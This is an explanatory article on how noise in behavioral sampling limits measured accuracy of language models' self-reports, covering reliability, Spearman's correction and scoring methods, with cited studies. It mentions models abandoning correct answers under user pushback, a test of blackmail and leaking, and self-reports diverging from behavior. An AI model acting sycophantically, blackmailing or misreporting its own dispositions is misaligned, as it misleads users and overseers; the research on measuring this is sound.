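# How noise in behavioral measurement limits the measured accuracy of language models' self-reports

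## What is compared when a model's self-report is checked against its behavior?

A language model's *self-report* is its answer to a question about its own behavior, such as how often it would refuse a request, how cautious it is, or how much weight it puts on price when it chooses between two apartments. Developers and safety researchers would like to know whether self-reports are accurate, because asking a model is faster than testing it and nobody can test it in every situation it will face after release. They usually check by comparing the self-report with the model's observed behavior. But the measure of behavior is also an estimate, normally based on a handful of sampled responses, which vary by chance. Even a perfectly accurate self-report will therefore disagree with the test result some of the time, and a researcher who forgets this will blame the report for errors in the test. Most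 of the tools for handling this problem come from psychologists, who met it in human testing and have had a correction for it since Charles Spearman published one in 1904.

### A model that gives way under pushback

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice exam questions in a few dozen subjects, from law to chemistry. Whenever it gets one right, the user objects and insists on a different option. Sometimes the model then drops its correct answer, which researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which chat models did this on 10–80% of items, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

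Before the test, the experimenters ask the model in how many of 100 conversations about each subject it would abandon a correct answer. The model's answers are 30 for law and 10 for chemistry. The experimenters then run 10 conversations in each subject and count how many times the model abandons a correct answer.

This is a simplified version of an experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The paper used 20 questions per subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The self-report question began "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", and the model had to reply with a whole-number percentage. The behavioral score was the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned once the user insisted on another option. Because only initially correct answers count, a model that first gets 12 of a subject's 20 questions right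 has a rate based on just 12 conversations.

Each subject in the example is a *condition*, meaning one cell in which the experimenters measure behavior. The model's tendency to give way under stated conditions is a *disposition*. The *true rate* for law is the share of law conversations in which the model would give way if the experimenters could sample forever, and the *measured rate* is the share in the 10 conversations they ran. The self-report is a claim about the true rate, but the experimenters can compare it only with the measured rate.

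A true rate is specific to a model, a pool of questions, the sampling settings and a style of objection. If the user merely asks "Are you sure?", the true rate may be quite different. The rate also describes what the model does but doesn't explain why. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that an answer changes only when the influence of the user's suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held the answer, so two models can share a rate of 30% for different reasons. A model could report its rate correctly and still give a wrong account of the cause.

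### True score plus error

Suppose the model gives way in exactly 30% of law conversations and reports 30%. Its report is perfectly accurate, but with 10 conversations the experimenters have only about a 27% chance of seeing it give way exactly three times. About 30% of the time, they will count at most one case or at least five, and the report will look wrong by at least 20 percentage points.

The classical model of measurement, which psychologists developed for human tests, puts this in one line:

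measured score = true score + error

The error must average to zero over many repetitions and be uncorrelated with the true score. Randomly sampled conversations meet both requirements. If the experimenters repeated the law test a thousand times, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

The "true score" is only the average of endless repetitions of the same measurement, and that average can itself be wrong. Suppose the program that grades the conversations counts every polite "you may have a point" as giving in. Every repetition will include the same error, so the true score will be too high, and more sampling won't correct it.

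Now look at all the subjects together. The measured rates differ from one another partly because the model really gives way more in some subjects and partly because of luck. Since the error has no relation to the true rates, the two sources of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) simply add up. *Reliability*, written R, is the share that comes from true differences:

R = variance of true rates / variance of measured rates

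If R were 1, repeating the whole test would reproduce every number, and if R were 0, all the differences between subjects would be due to chance.

In the running example, suppose the true rates average 30% across subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a variance of 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. Ten conversations per subject add an error variance of about 0.019 on average. Reliability is then 0.0225 / 0.0413, or about 0.55, so nearly half of the variation in the measured rates is noise. This much noise can hide even a large difference between two subjects. If their true rates are 20% and 40%, ten conversations with each will put the measured rates in the wrong order about one time in ten and produce a tie about one time in eight.

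Most studies summarize the agreement between report and behavior with a *correlation*. The usual version, Pearson's r, is +1 when the reported and measured rates lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Because r ignores level, a model that reports 10 points too little in every subject can still have a correlation of +1, so researchers often give the average error as well. Pearson's r is also undefined when either set of rates is constant. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 0% for every subject, and they counted the correlation as zero in such cases.

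Error in the measured rates of behavior pulls their correlation with self-reports toward zero. If the measured rates have a reliability of 0.55, even a perfect self-report would be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.74, the square root of the reliability.

### Across conditions or across models

Two kinds of study go by the name of testing a model's self-knowledge, and readers often mix them up.

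The pushback example compares topics within one model to test whether the model can tell where it gives way. Blandfort and Pawar made within-model comparisons throughout. They computed the correlation between self-reports and behavior for each model on each of nine behavioral tests, then averaged the results. When the models had only a description of the situation to go on, the average correlation was 0.04.

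The alternative is to take one trait and compare models with each other, for example to test whether models that call themselves cautious act cautiously. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits and had 151 people rate samples of their responses. Each model is a condition and contributes one point to the correlation between self-reports and ratings. For guardedness, roughly the habit of refusing ambiguous requests and playing it safe, that correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it well above the average.

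A good result in one design does not imply a good result in the other. Here are two invented models and three subjects:

| | Law | Chemistry | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, self-report | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Model A, true rate | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B, self-report | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model B, true rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Within each model, the correlation between self-report and true rate is +1, but the model that reports giving way less on average actually gives way more. The reverse can also happen. If every model reported its correct overall average for every subject, the self-reports would rank the models perfectly but would not show how each model's rate of giving way varies by subject.

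Even within one model, the comparison depends on what the experimenters vary. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each model about 54 times per task under different settings, such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and correlated stated intentions with behavior across those runs. On a sycophancy task modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, the average correlation was +0.47 when the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, but agreement fell sharply when they were in separate conversations. This result concerns whether a model's statements carry over from one conversation to another, and it doesn't show whether a model can correctly report that it is weaker in law than in chemistry.

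### Native and instilled dispositions

The tendency of the model in the example to give way in 30% of law conversations is a *native disposition*, meaning that the experimenters did not train it in. Because they set no intended rate, they can only learn the rate by sampling the model's behavior.

An *instilled disposition* is one that experimenters train into a model, toward a target they know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Fine-tuning is further training on a modest set of examples. For instance, a model chose on Macbeth's behalf between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute, the experimenters had drawn a random weight between −100 and +100. The training data contained 50 choices per character that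 followed from those weights, but not the weights themselves. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

A self-report describes what the model does now, so checking it requires measuring the model's current behavior, even when the target of its training is known. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated from those choices the weights that the model now used. They first compared these learned weights with the targets to see how well the training had worked. The correlations were 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They presumably fall short of 1 partly because the models learned imperfectly and partly because weights estimated from 50 choices contain error, but the correlation alone cannot separate the two. Plunkett and colleagues then compared the self-reports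 with the learned weights and found correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

Another 100 characters were not used in the training and had no targets, so the models' self-reports about them could be compared only with the weights estimated from the models' choices. Before any training in self-description, the correlation between the two was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini.

Some studies of instilled dispositions score self-reports without measuring how often the model shows the behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to show particular behaviors, such as adding errors when a user asks for a spelling correction. They counted a model's self-report as correct if it matched a written description of the behavior, so chance variation in a sample of 10 conversations cannot affect the score. However, the description records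 what the experimenters meant to instil, which may differ from what the model does. They filtered the training examples to make sure these showed the behavior, so the finished model probably shows it too.

Nothing comparable exists for native dispositions, which include most of what a developer would want to ask about, such as whether a model gives way to users, exploits loopholes, or lies under pressure.

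### What a low score can mean

Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists a "behavioral-report disconnect" among the threats to such research. For example, a model might score high on conscientiousness items but show no matching pattern when completing tasks. The usual evidence for a disconnect is a low correlation between self-reports and behavior, but a low correlation has more than one possible cause. Lin also warns that unreliable measurement undermines whatever researchers build on it.

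Suppose the pushback test yields a correlation of 0.2. If the true rates spread by 15 points and each subject has 10 conversations, the self-report is probably poor, because a perfect report should yield a correlation near 0.74. With only one or two conversations per subject, the same 0.2 would be much weaker evidence of a poor self-report, because the measurement would be mostly noise.

Reliability also falls when the model behaves in nearly the same way in every subject. If the true rates spread by 5 points instead of 15 and everything else stays the same, reliability drops from 0.55 to 0.11, even though the experimenters tested just as carefully. They would need about 100 conversations per subject to get back to 0.55. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and how much the model's behavior differs across the conditions being compared.

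Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's behavior on the sycophancy task did not repeat from one conversation to the next under matched settings. There was therefore no stable difference between settings for a self-report to capture, so the collapse of the correlation between self-report and behavior across conversations cannot by itself show that the self-report was inaccurate.

Blandfort and Pawar dealt with the ambiguity by excluding 15 of their 108 combinations of model and test before scoring anything. They counted versions of a model with and without reasoning separately. In six of the excluded combinations, the measured rates varied but had a reliability below 0.5. In the other nine, the behavior never occurred. GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in 20 samples of each of 24 variants of a test built on blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction. A self-report of 0% would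 have matched all of those measured rates, but its correlation with them would have been undefined.

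## How does noise limit the correlation between report and behavior?

When measured rates have a reliability of 0.55, even a perfect self-report should correlate with them at only about 0.74. The formula for this limit also covers reports that are imperfect or noisy, but it relies on assumptions that a real experiment can violate.

### The attenuation formula

Take the model that sometimes drops a correct answer when the user objects. Let B be its true rate of giving way in a subject and b the rate that the experimenters measure. Then

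b = B + e

where e is the error due to the luck of the particular conversations they ran. The self-report can contain luck as well. A model that answers 30 for law may answer 20 or 35 when the experimenters repeat the question, because it samples its words at random. Let S be the average of its answers over endless repetitions and s the answer it happened to give:

s = S + d

Pearson's r divides the *covariance* of two sets of numbers by the product of their standard deviations. To find the covariance of reports and rates, take each subject, multiply the distance of its report from the average report by the distance of its rate from the average rate, and then average these products over all subjects. The covariance of two sums splits into parts, just as the product of two sums does:

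cov(s, b) = cov(S, B) + cov(S, e) + cov(d, B) + cov(d, e)

The last three terms drop out for these reasons:

- Errors in the measured rates average zero in every subject, whatever the model reports about it, so cov(S, e) is zero. Random sampling of conversations ensures this.
- Errors in the report also average zero in every subject, so cov(d, B) is zero. This follows from the definition of S as the model's average answer.
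- Errors in the report have nothing to do with errors in the measured rate, so cov(d, e) is zero. This can fail, for instance when the model describes itself and shows the behavior in the same conversation.

Only cov(S, B) remains, so noise does not change the top of the fraction. It does enlarge the bottom, because noisy scores spread out more than true ones. Reliability is the true variance divided by the measured variance, so the standard deviation of the measured rates is the true standard deviation divided by √R. The same goes for the reports. Putting both into the fraction gives

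observed r = true r × √(R of report × R of behavior)

where the true r is the correlation between S and B. For a perfect report without noise, the true r and the reliability of the report are both 1, which leaves √R of behavior. This is the *ceiling*. It is an expected value, so in a single study a perfect report may score somewhat above or below it.

In his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* (1927), Udny Yule derived the same result from the condition that, of the two true scores and the two errors, only the true scores correlate with each other. He also pointed out that the errors may still be larger for some true scores than for others, as happens with rates. Over ten conversations, the typical error is 16 percentage points when the true rate is 50% and 7 points when it is 5%. The formula still holds because the errors average zero in both cases.

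### The reliability of a measured rate

For rates, it is possible to work out R from the number of conversations. Score each conversation as 1 if the model gives way and 0 if it doesn't. In a subject where the true rate is p, a single conversation has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent conversations has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over all subjects and V the variance of the true rates. Then

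R = V / (V + W/n)

Multiplying top and bottom by n/V gives

R = n / (n + k), where k = W/V

The *noise ratio* k compares the chance variation in a single conversation with the real differences between subjects. It equals the number of conversations per subject needed for R to reach one half.

*Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* (Schumacker, 1996) gives a more general method that works for any score with a known standard error. It subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance, then divides the result by the observed variance. The squared standard error of a rate is p(1 − p)/n, so the two methods agree for rates.

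The noise ratio depends only on the mean m and the variance V of the true rates, because the average of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) − V. So

k = m(1 − m)/V − 1

For the model whose true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points, k is 0.21/0.0225 − 1, or about 8.3. Ten conversations then give a reliability of 10/18.3, or about 0.55, as before.

If some subjects have fewer conversations than others, as happens when only initially correct answers count, the right n is the harmonic mean of the conversation counts, provided that the number of conversations is unrelated to the true rate. The harmonic mean gives more weight to small samples. If half the subjects have 5 conversations and half have 20, the ordinary average is 12.5 but the harmonic mean is 8.

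Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) make the same distinction between a measured rate and a hidden one in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They tested whether irrelevant text placed before a question changes a model's answer. They sampled 20 responses per question without the added text and 20 with it, and treated the share of correct responses in each set as an estimate of an underlying probability. The two shares will differ by chance even if the text has no effect, so they estimated the difference expected from chance and subtracted it.

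### A worked example

A firmer model might give way in 20% of conversations on average, with true rates across subjects that follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The model would give way less than 10% of the time in about 23% of subjects, and more than 40% of the time in about 7%. The variance is 0.01455, so k is 0.16/0.01455 − 1, or 10.

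The last column shows the correlation the experimenters should expect to observe if the reports contain no noise and correlate with the true rates at 0.6.

| Conversations per subject | Reliability | Ceiling | A true correlation of 0.6 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

With 10 conversations per subject, noise makes a fairly good self-report look mediocre. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance that one measure accounts for in the other, falls by half, from 36% to 18%.

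The first few dozen conversations per subject raise the ceiling on the correlation the most. Increasing the number from 10 to 40 raises it by 0.19, while the next 50 conversations add only about 0.05. For a test with 57 subjects, like MMLU, the total rises from 570 conversations to 2,280 and then to 5,130.

### Why more subjects don't help

Adding more subjects while keeping 10 conversations in each makes the estimated correlation more precise, but the estimate still centers on 0.42. With 57 subjects, the 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.42 runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.61, which includes the true value of 0.6. With 570 subjects, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.49, so the larger study could lead a researcher to wrongly rule out 0.6.

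Yule warned his students that increasing the number of observations could not reduce the gap between the observed and the true correlation. By observations he meant pairs of scores, and in the pushback test each subject supplies one pair. Running more conversations per subject does reduce the gap, because it raises R.

Changing the subjects in the test can also change the ceiling, because V depends on them. If the experimenters replace ten similar branches of medicine with subjects in which the model behaves very differently, the true rates will spread out and reliability will rise. But this also changes the question being tested, since it may be easier for the model to report how its behavior differs between law and chemistry than between cardiology and neurology.

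### Behavior that barely varies

Reliability can be low even when each rate is measured precisely. Suppose a model gives way in only 1% of conversations on average, and the standard deviation of its true rates across subjects is 1 point. Then k is 0.0099/0.0001 − 1, or 98. If the experimenters run 100 conversations per subject, their measured rates will typically be off by only 1 point, but half the variation in measured rates between subjects will come from chance.

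Measurements of the firmer model from the table would have a larger absolute error, typically nearly 4 points with 100 conversations per subject. Their reliability would still be 0.91, because the model's true rates differ between subjects by much more than that.

If the model gives way at the same rate in every subject, V is zero. Any differences in the measured rates are due only to chance, and R is zero however large n becomes. If the model never gives way, the measured rates are all zero, and R is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

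GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in Blandfort and Pawar's 480 samples across 24 test variants. If the true rate had been 1% in every variant, the chance of seeing no harmful action would have been under 1%. So the average rate is almost certainly very low, and a self-report of 50% would clearly be wrong. But the samples cannot show whether the model knows in which variants it is more likely to misbehave, because there is no sign that it misbehaves more in some than in others. Correlation is the wrong score for such a case, and average error is a better one.

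Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text seemed to have little effect on GPT-4.1's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set. But the model got only 3.8% of the questions right to begin with, and they noted that its apparent stability could partly reflect a floor effect, since its score had little room to fall. Tests for rare misbehavior should have the same problem, and it will get worse as developers train the misbehavior away.

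### Spearman's correction

Since noise shrinks a correlation by a known factor, a researcher can divide by that factor to undo the shrinkage:

corrected r = observed r / √(R of report × R of behavior)

Spearman published this correction in a 1904 paper. The Personality Project, a psychology website, credits that paper with introducing the idea of reliability.

In the table's example, correcting an observed correlation of 0.42 at 10 conversations per subject gives 0.42/0.71, or about 0.6. For the ambiguous correlation of 0.2 from the first pushback test, where k is 8.3, the corrected value is 0.27 with 10 conversations per subject and 0.61 with one.

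Correcting for noise barely raises a correlation near zero unless the reliability is very low. If every test that Blandfort and Pawar kept had a reliability of exactly 0.5, their threshold, the correction would raise their average correlation only from 0.04 to 0.06.

Spearman's method requires repeated measurements. Suppose the experimenters run the whole study twice, with new reports (s1 and s2) and new conversations (b1 and b2). The errors in the two runs are independent, so the covariance of b1 and b2 is just the variance of the true rates, and the correlation between b1 and b2 is the reliability of one run. The researcher can then calculate

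corrected r = √[r(s1, b2) × r(s2, b1)] / √[r(s1, s2) × r(b1, b2)]

Yule considered this version safer than Spearman's original, which also used the correlations between report and behavior from the same run. In this version, each set of reports is correlated only with behavior from the other run, so a disturbance that affects both report and behavior in one run cannot inflate the result.

Yule also described how to partly check the assumptions by correlating s1 − s2 with b1 − b2. The subtraction removes the true scores and leaves only errors, so the correlation should be close to zero if the assumptions hold. But it can also be near zero when they fail, because if errors correlate as strongly across the two runs as within each run, those correlations cancel out.

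The corrected correlation sometimes exceeds 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. This can happen by chance. When a self-report is perfect, the observed correlation will land above its ceiling about half the time, and the corrected value will then exceed 1. Schumacker is therefore too quick to take a value above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random. Schumacker also advises researchers to report 1.0 in these cases, but replacing 1.15 with 1.0 hides how uncertain the estimate was. It would be better to report the uncorrected value, the reliability and an interval.

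### Does the corrected figure mean anything?

Psychologists argued about the correction from the start. Spearman (1910) reported that his critics had retreated to what he called a more moderate position. They now accepted the formula for truly accidental errors, but denied that the differences between repeated psychological measurements were accidental. A person who takes a test twice may do better the second time because of practice, or worse because of fatigue. The second test then measures something slightly different from the first, so the critics considered a formula that combines the two meaningless. Yule had by then given a simpler proof of the formula, so the algebra was no longer in doubt.

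This objection is much weaker for language models. A model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember earlier conversations unless the experimenters supply them. Its thousandth law conversation comes from the same distribution as its first. The objection still applies if the developer updates the model between the two runs, or if the experimenters put all the repetitions into one long conversation, where each answer can influence the next.

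Another complaint is that the corrected figure is hypothetical. The experimenters observed 0.42, and 0.6 is a calculation of what they would have observed without measurement error. Schumacker relays related warnings from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that correcting a correlation does not improve the measures or their ability to predict, and does not replace precise measurement. Muchinsky also warns against comparing corrected correlations directly with uncorrected ones or using corrected correlations in significance tests.

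The usual defense of the correction is that the question is about true scores, not measured ones. The statistician Karl Jöreskog, whom Schumacker quotes, described the corrected coefficient as the correlation between the true scores of two tests. This defense suits self-reports well because they are claims about the true rate. It would be a mistake to mark a report down because ten conversations happened to go unusually well or badly.

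Experimenters can also check the correction on language models in a way that Spearman couldn't with people. Taking the same test a thousand times would change a person, but experimenters can run a thousand new conversations with a model. A correction from 0.42 to 0.6 is a prediction of the correlation they would observe with a much larger n. In the example, 990 conversations per subject would give a reliability of 0.99, so the observed correlation should be very close to 0.6. If it stays near 0.42, the assumptions or the estimate of reliability were wrong.

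Muchinsky's warnings still hold. Someone who wants to predict the results of the next ten conversations in each subject can expect a correlation of only 0.42, because those results will also be noisy. His warning about comparisons is especially relevant when studies use different sample sizes. An uncorrected 0.42 from 10 conversations per subject and an uncorrected 0.57 from 90 may describe equally accurate self-reports, but a reader who sees only those two numbers will think one model's self-reports are more accurate. The correction also adds no evidence to a significance test. If R is known, dividing by 0.71 turns 0.42 into 0.6 and the interval of 0.18 to 0.61 into one of 0.25 to 0.87, so the estimate becomes larger but less precise.

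### Correcting one side or both

Dividing by both reliabilities removes the noise in the self-report as well as the noise in the behavior. Whether a researcher should do this depends on what they want to know.

Suppose the model's average answers correlate with its true rates at 0.6, but a single answer has a reliability of 0.8 because the model answers slightly differently each time. With 10 conversations per subject, the measured behavior has a reliability of 0.5, so the experimenters should expect a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.38. If they correct only for the noise in the behavior, they get 0.54, and if they also correct for the noise in the answers, they get 0.6.

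Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.54 measures the accuracy of a single answer, which is what matters to a developer who asks the model once and acts on the reply. If the model reports 30 today and 10 tomorrow when its true rate hasn't changed, at least one answer is wrong, and the developer has no reason to excuse the error as noise. Correcting only for noise in the behavioral measurement is therefore the better default for most studies of self-report accuracy.

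The 0.6 is the accuracy of the model's average answer. It is the right figure if the developer will ask many times and use the average, or wants to know whether the model has any stable information about itself that its individual answers express imperfectly. Here too, averaging repeated answers can replace much of the correction. Averaging five independent answers per subject would raise the reliability of the report from 0.8 to 0.95, and its correlation with the true rates from 0.54 to 0.59.

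Researchers in neighboring fields also correct for error in only one of the two measures. Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, had a program score people's written descriptions of their mood and correlated the scores with standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. They corrected for error in the questionnaires but not in the program's scores, because the reliability of those scores is uncertain and dividing by too low an estimate would have made the program look better than it was.

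In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the student's answers to six others. Larger models reproduced the correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated them. Noise in the human data could have produced this apparent exaggeration. Students' answers contain error, which weakens the correlations among them, so a model that had learned the true correlations would seem to exaggerate them. Hsu and colleagues tested this explanation with a one-sided correction, adjusting the human correlations for unreliability. The correction reduced the exaggeration, but in models with at least 7 billion parameters, the predicted correlations still rose 1.19 to 1.39 times as steeply as the corrected human ones.

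They estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items agree with each other. Alpha is riskier when the respondent is a language model. Lin warns that a model trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every socially desirable item, which makes the items agree and raises alpha even though the answers do little to distinguish separate traits. A researcher who uses an inflated alpha to correct the correlation for noise in the self-reports will divide by too large a number and correct too little.

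## How does noise affect exact-match accuracy and errors in predicted rates?

The ceiling of √R applies only to correlations, and many studies score self-reports in other ways. Some ask the model to predict a single response and count how often the prediction is correct, a score called exact match. Others measure how far the reported rate is from the measured one. Noise also limits these scores, but by different amounts, so each needs its own correction.

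### Predicting a single response

Suppose the experimenters in the pushback test ask for a yes-or-no prediction instead of a percentage. For each exam question, they ask the model whether it would give way if the user objected, then run one conversation. If the model gives way on that question with probability p, the best prediction is the more likely outcome, which happens with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling on exact-match accuracy for the whole test is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all questions.

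Suppose a model gives way 95% of the time on a third of the questions, 70% of the time on another third, and 50% of the time on the rest. If it predicts these rates correctly and always names the more likely outcome, it will be right on 95%, 70% and 50% of the questions in the three groups, or 72% overall. The errors on the other 28% come from randomness in its behavior, but a reader might attribute them to poor self-prediction.

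The expected score drops further if the model predicts "yes" with probability p, matching its behavior, instead of always predicting the more likely outcome. Prediction and behavior then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 66% on this test, even though the model has the same information about itself in both cases.

If a model gives one of two possible responses with probability p, two independent runs of the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is never more than the accuracy ceiling, max(p, 1 − p), so running every question twice gives a lower bound for the ceiling. Running each question ten times and treating the share of the more common response as its true frequency is riskier. Ten responses to a 50:50 question rarely split evenly, and the more common one makes up 62% of them on average, so this method overestimates the ceiling.

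Extra responses are more useful for scoring. If one outcome has an 80% chance, a correct prediction matches a single response 80% of the time and the majority of nine responses 98% of the time. If the chance is 55%, using nine responses raises the match rate only from 55% to 62%.

### Correcting the accuracy

For yes-or-no predictions, it is possible to work back from the observed accuracy to the share of good predictions. Let a be the share of reports that name the likelier outcome, and let m now stand for how often that outcome occurs. A report can be right because it named the likelier outcome and that outcome occurred, or because it named the less likely outcome and that one occurred instead. So

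observed accuracy = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

and solving for a gives

a = (observed accuracy − (1 − m)) / (2m − 1)

If the likelier outcome occurs 80% of the time (m = 0.8) and the observed accuracy is 74%, then a is 0.54/0.6, which means the model named the likelier outcome 90% of the time. Most of its apparent errors came from the 20% of cases in which the less likely outcome occurred.

The correction becomes less precise as m approaches 0.5, because the denominator approaches zero, and it can't be used at exactly 0.5, where neither outcome is likelier. When m is 0.55, a model that is always right about the likelier outcome scores 55% and one that is always wrong scores 45%, a difference of only 10 points. With 500 questions and a true a of 90%, the 95% margin of error on a is about 6 points when m is 0.8 but 44 points when m is 0.55.

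The formula also assumes that a is unrelated to m. This is doubtful, because a model is probably better at predicting what it nearly always does. Suppose m is 0.95 for half the questions and 0.65 for the other half, and the model names the likelier outcome every time in the first half but 80% of the time in the second. The average m is still 0.8 and the average a is still 90%, but the observed accuracy is 77%, so the formula gives 95% instead of 90%. If the experimenters have enough responses to sort the questions by m, they can correct each group separately and get the right values, 100% and 80%.

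With more than two possible responses, the formula must also include how often a wrongly named response occurs anyway. Suppose a model predicts the second letter of its answer with 49% accuracy and m is 0.8. If the letters it wrongly names never occur, a is 61%. If they occur 20% of the time, the most that m allows, a is 48%.

Another option is to score only clear cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Each model had to say whether an edit would shift the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted "yes" as correct if the measured shift was at least 50 points and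 "no" as correct if it was at most 15, and excluded cases in between.

The difference between two rates based on 30 responses each has a standard error of at most 13 percentage points, so an edit with no effect will almost never look like a 50-point shift. The resulting labels are much less noisy than single responses would be. But the accuracy describes only edits with a large effect or hardly any, and a model might do much worse on edits with moderate effects.

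### Errors in predicted rates

Suppose the model gives way in 20% of conversations about a subject and correctly reports that rate. If the rate is measured from 10 conversations, the measurement will differ from the report by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the average squared difference will be 0.016, with rates expressed as fractions. With 40 conversations, these figures fall to 5.0 points and 0.004.

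Squared error is the easier of the two to correct. If s is the reported rate and p the true one, then

expected squared error = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The expected squared error is the sum of the report's own error and noise, and the experimenters can subtract the noise. A report of 30% in this subject would have an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.016, or 0.026, and subtracting 0.016 leaves the report's own error of 0.01.

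In practice p is unknown, so the experimenters have to use the measured rate b. Replacing p(1 − p)/n with b(1 − b)/n removes slightly too little, because b(1 − b) is on average smaller than p(1 − p), especially when n is small. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n fixes this. The corrected error for a single subject will sometimes be negative. The experimenters should keep these negative values when they average over subjects, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

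Absolute error has no such simple correction. The report of 30% has an expected absolute error of 13.2 points against 10 conversations. Subtracting the 9.7 points expected for a perfect report leaves 3.5, although the report is 10 points from the true rate. Noise adds much less to a bad report's absolute error than to a good one's, because many of the chance errors move the measured rate closer to the bad report, which offsets much of the effect of those that move it further away.

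For rare behavior, absolute error can be lower for a wrong report than for a correct one. If the model gives way 5% of the time, 10 conversations will usually show no cases. A report of 0% then has an expected absolute error of 5.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the correct report of 5%. A study of rare misbehavior that uses absolute error will therefore tend to rank a model that denies the behavior above one that reports it correctly. Squared error doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is always lowest for the true rate.

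To find out only whether a model generally overstates or understates a behavior, experimenters can average the signed differences between its reported and measured rates, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Noise that averages zero doesn't change the expected result, even with one conversation per subject. In the earlier example with 57 subjects and 10 conversations in each, a single measured rate is typically off by 14 points, but the average over all subjects is typically off by less than 2. The signed average is a poor measure of accuracy on individual subjects, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that reports 20 points too much for law and 20 points too little for chemistry has an average bias of zero. Errors by the program that grades the conversations can bias the signed average, because they need not average zero.

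### The *Looking Inward* experiment

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on exact-match self-prediction. The experiment tested whether a model has *privileged access* to its own behavior, meaning information about itself that another model could not get by studying examples of its behavior.

Binder and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A typical question asked what the second character of the model's response would be if it were given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If the model would say "Togo", the right answer is "o". Other questions asked about the first word of the response, whether a number would be odd or even, which options the model would choose on a multiple-choice test, or whether it would take the more wealth-seeking of two actions. The researchers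 asked about these properties rather than the full response because a model could predict the full response by ignoring the hypothetical framing and answering the question inside it. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

To measure the model's actual behavior, they asked it the original question in a separate conversation and recorded one response at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

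They compared the accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the model's most common answer for that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time without any knowledge of the particular sequence. The useful range runs from this baseline to the ceiling, so when the baseline is 60% and the ceiling is 72%, an accuracy of 70% is close to the best achievable.

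Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may have come from fewer refusals, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error.

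In their main test, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior and compared how well the two models predicted the first model's responses.

| Model whose behavior is the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

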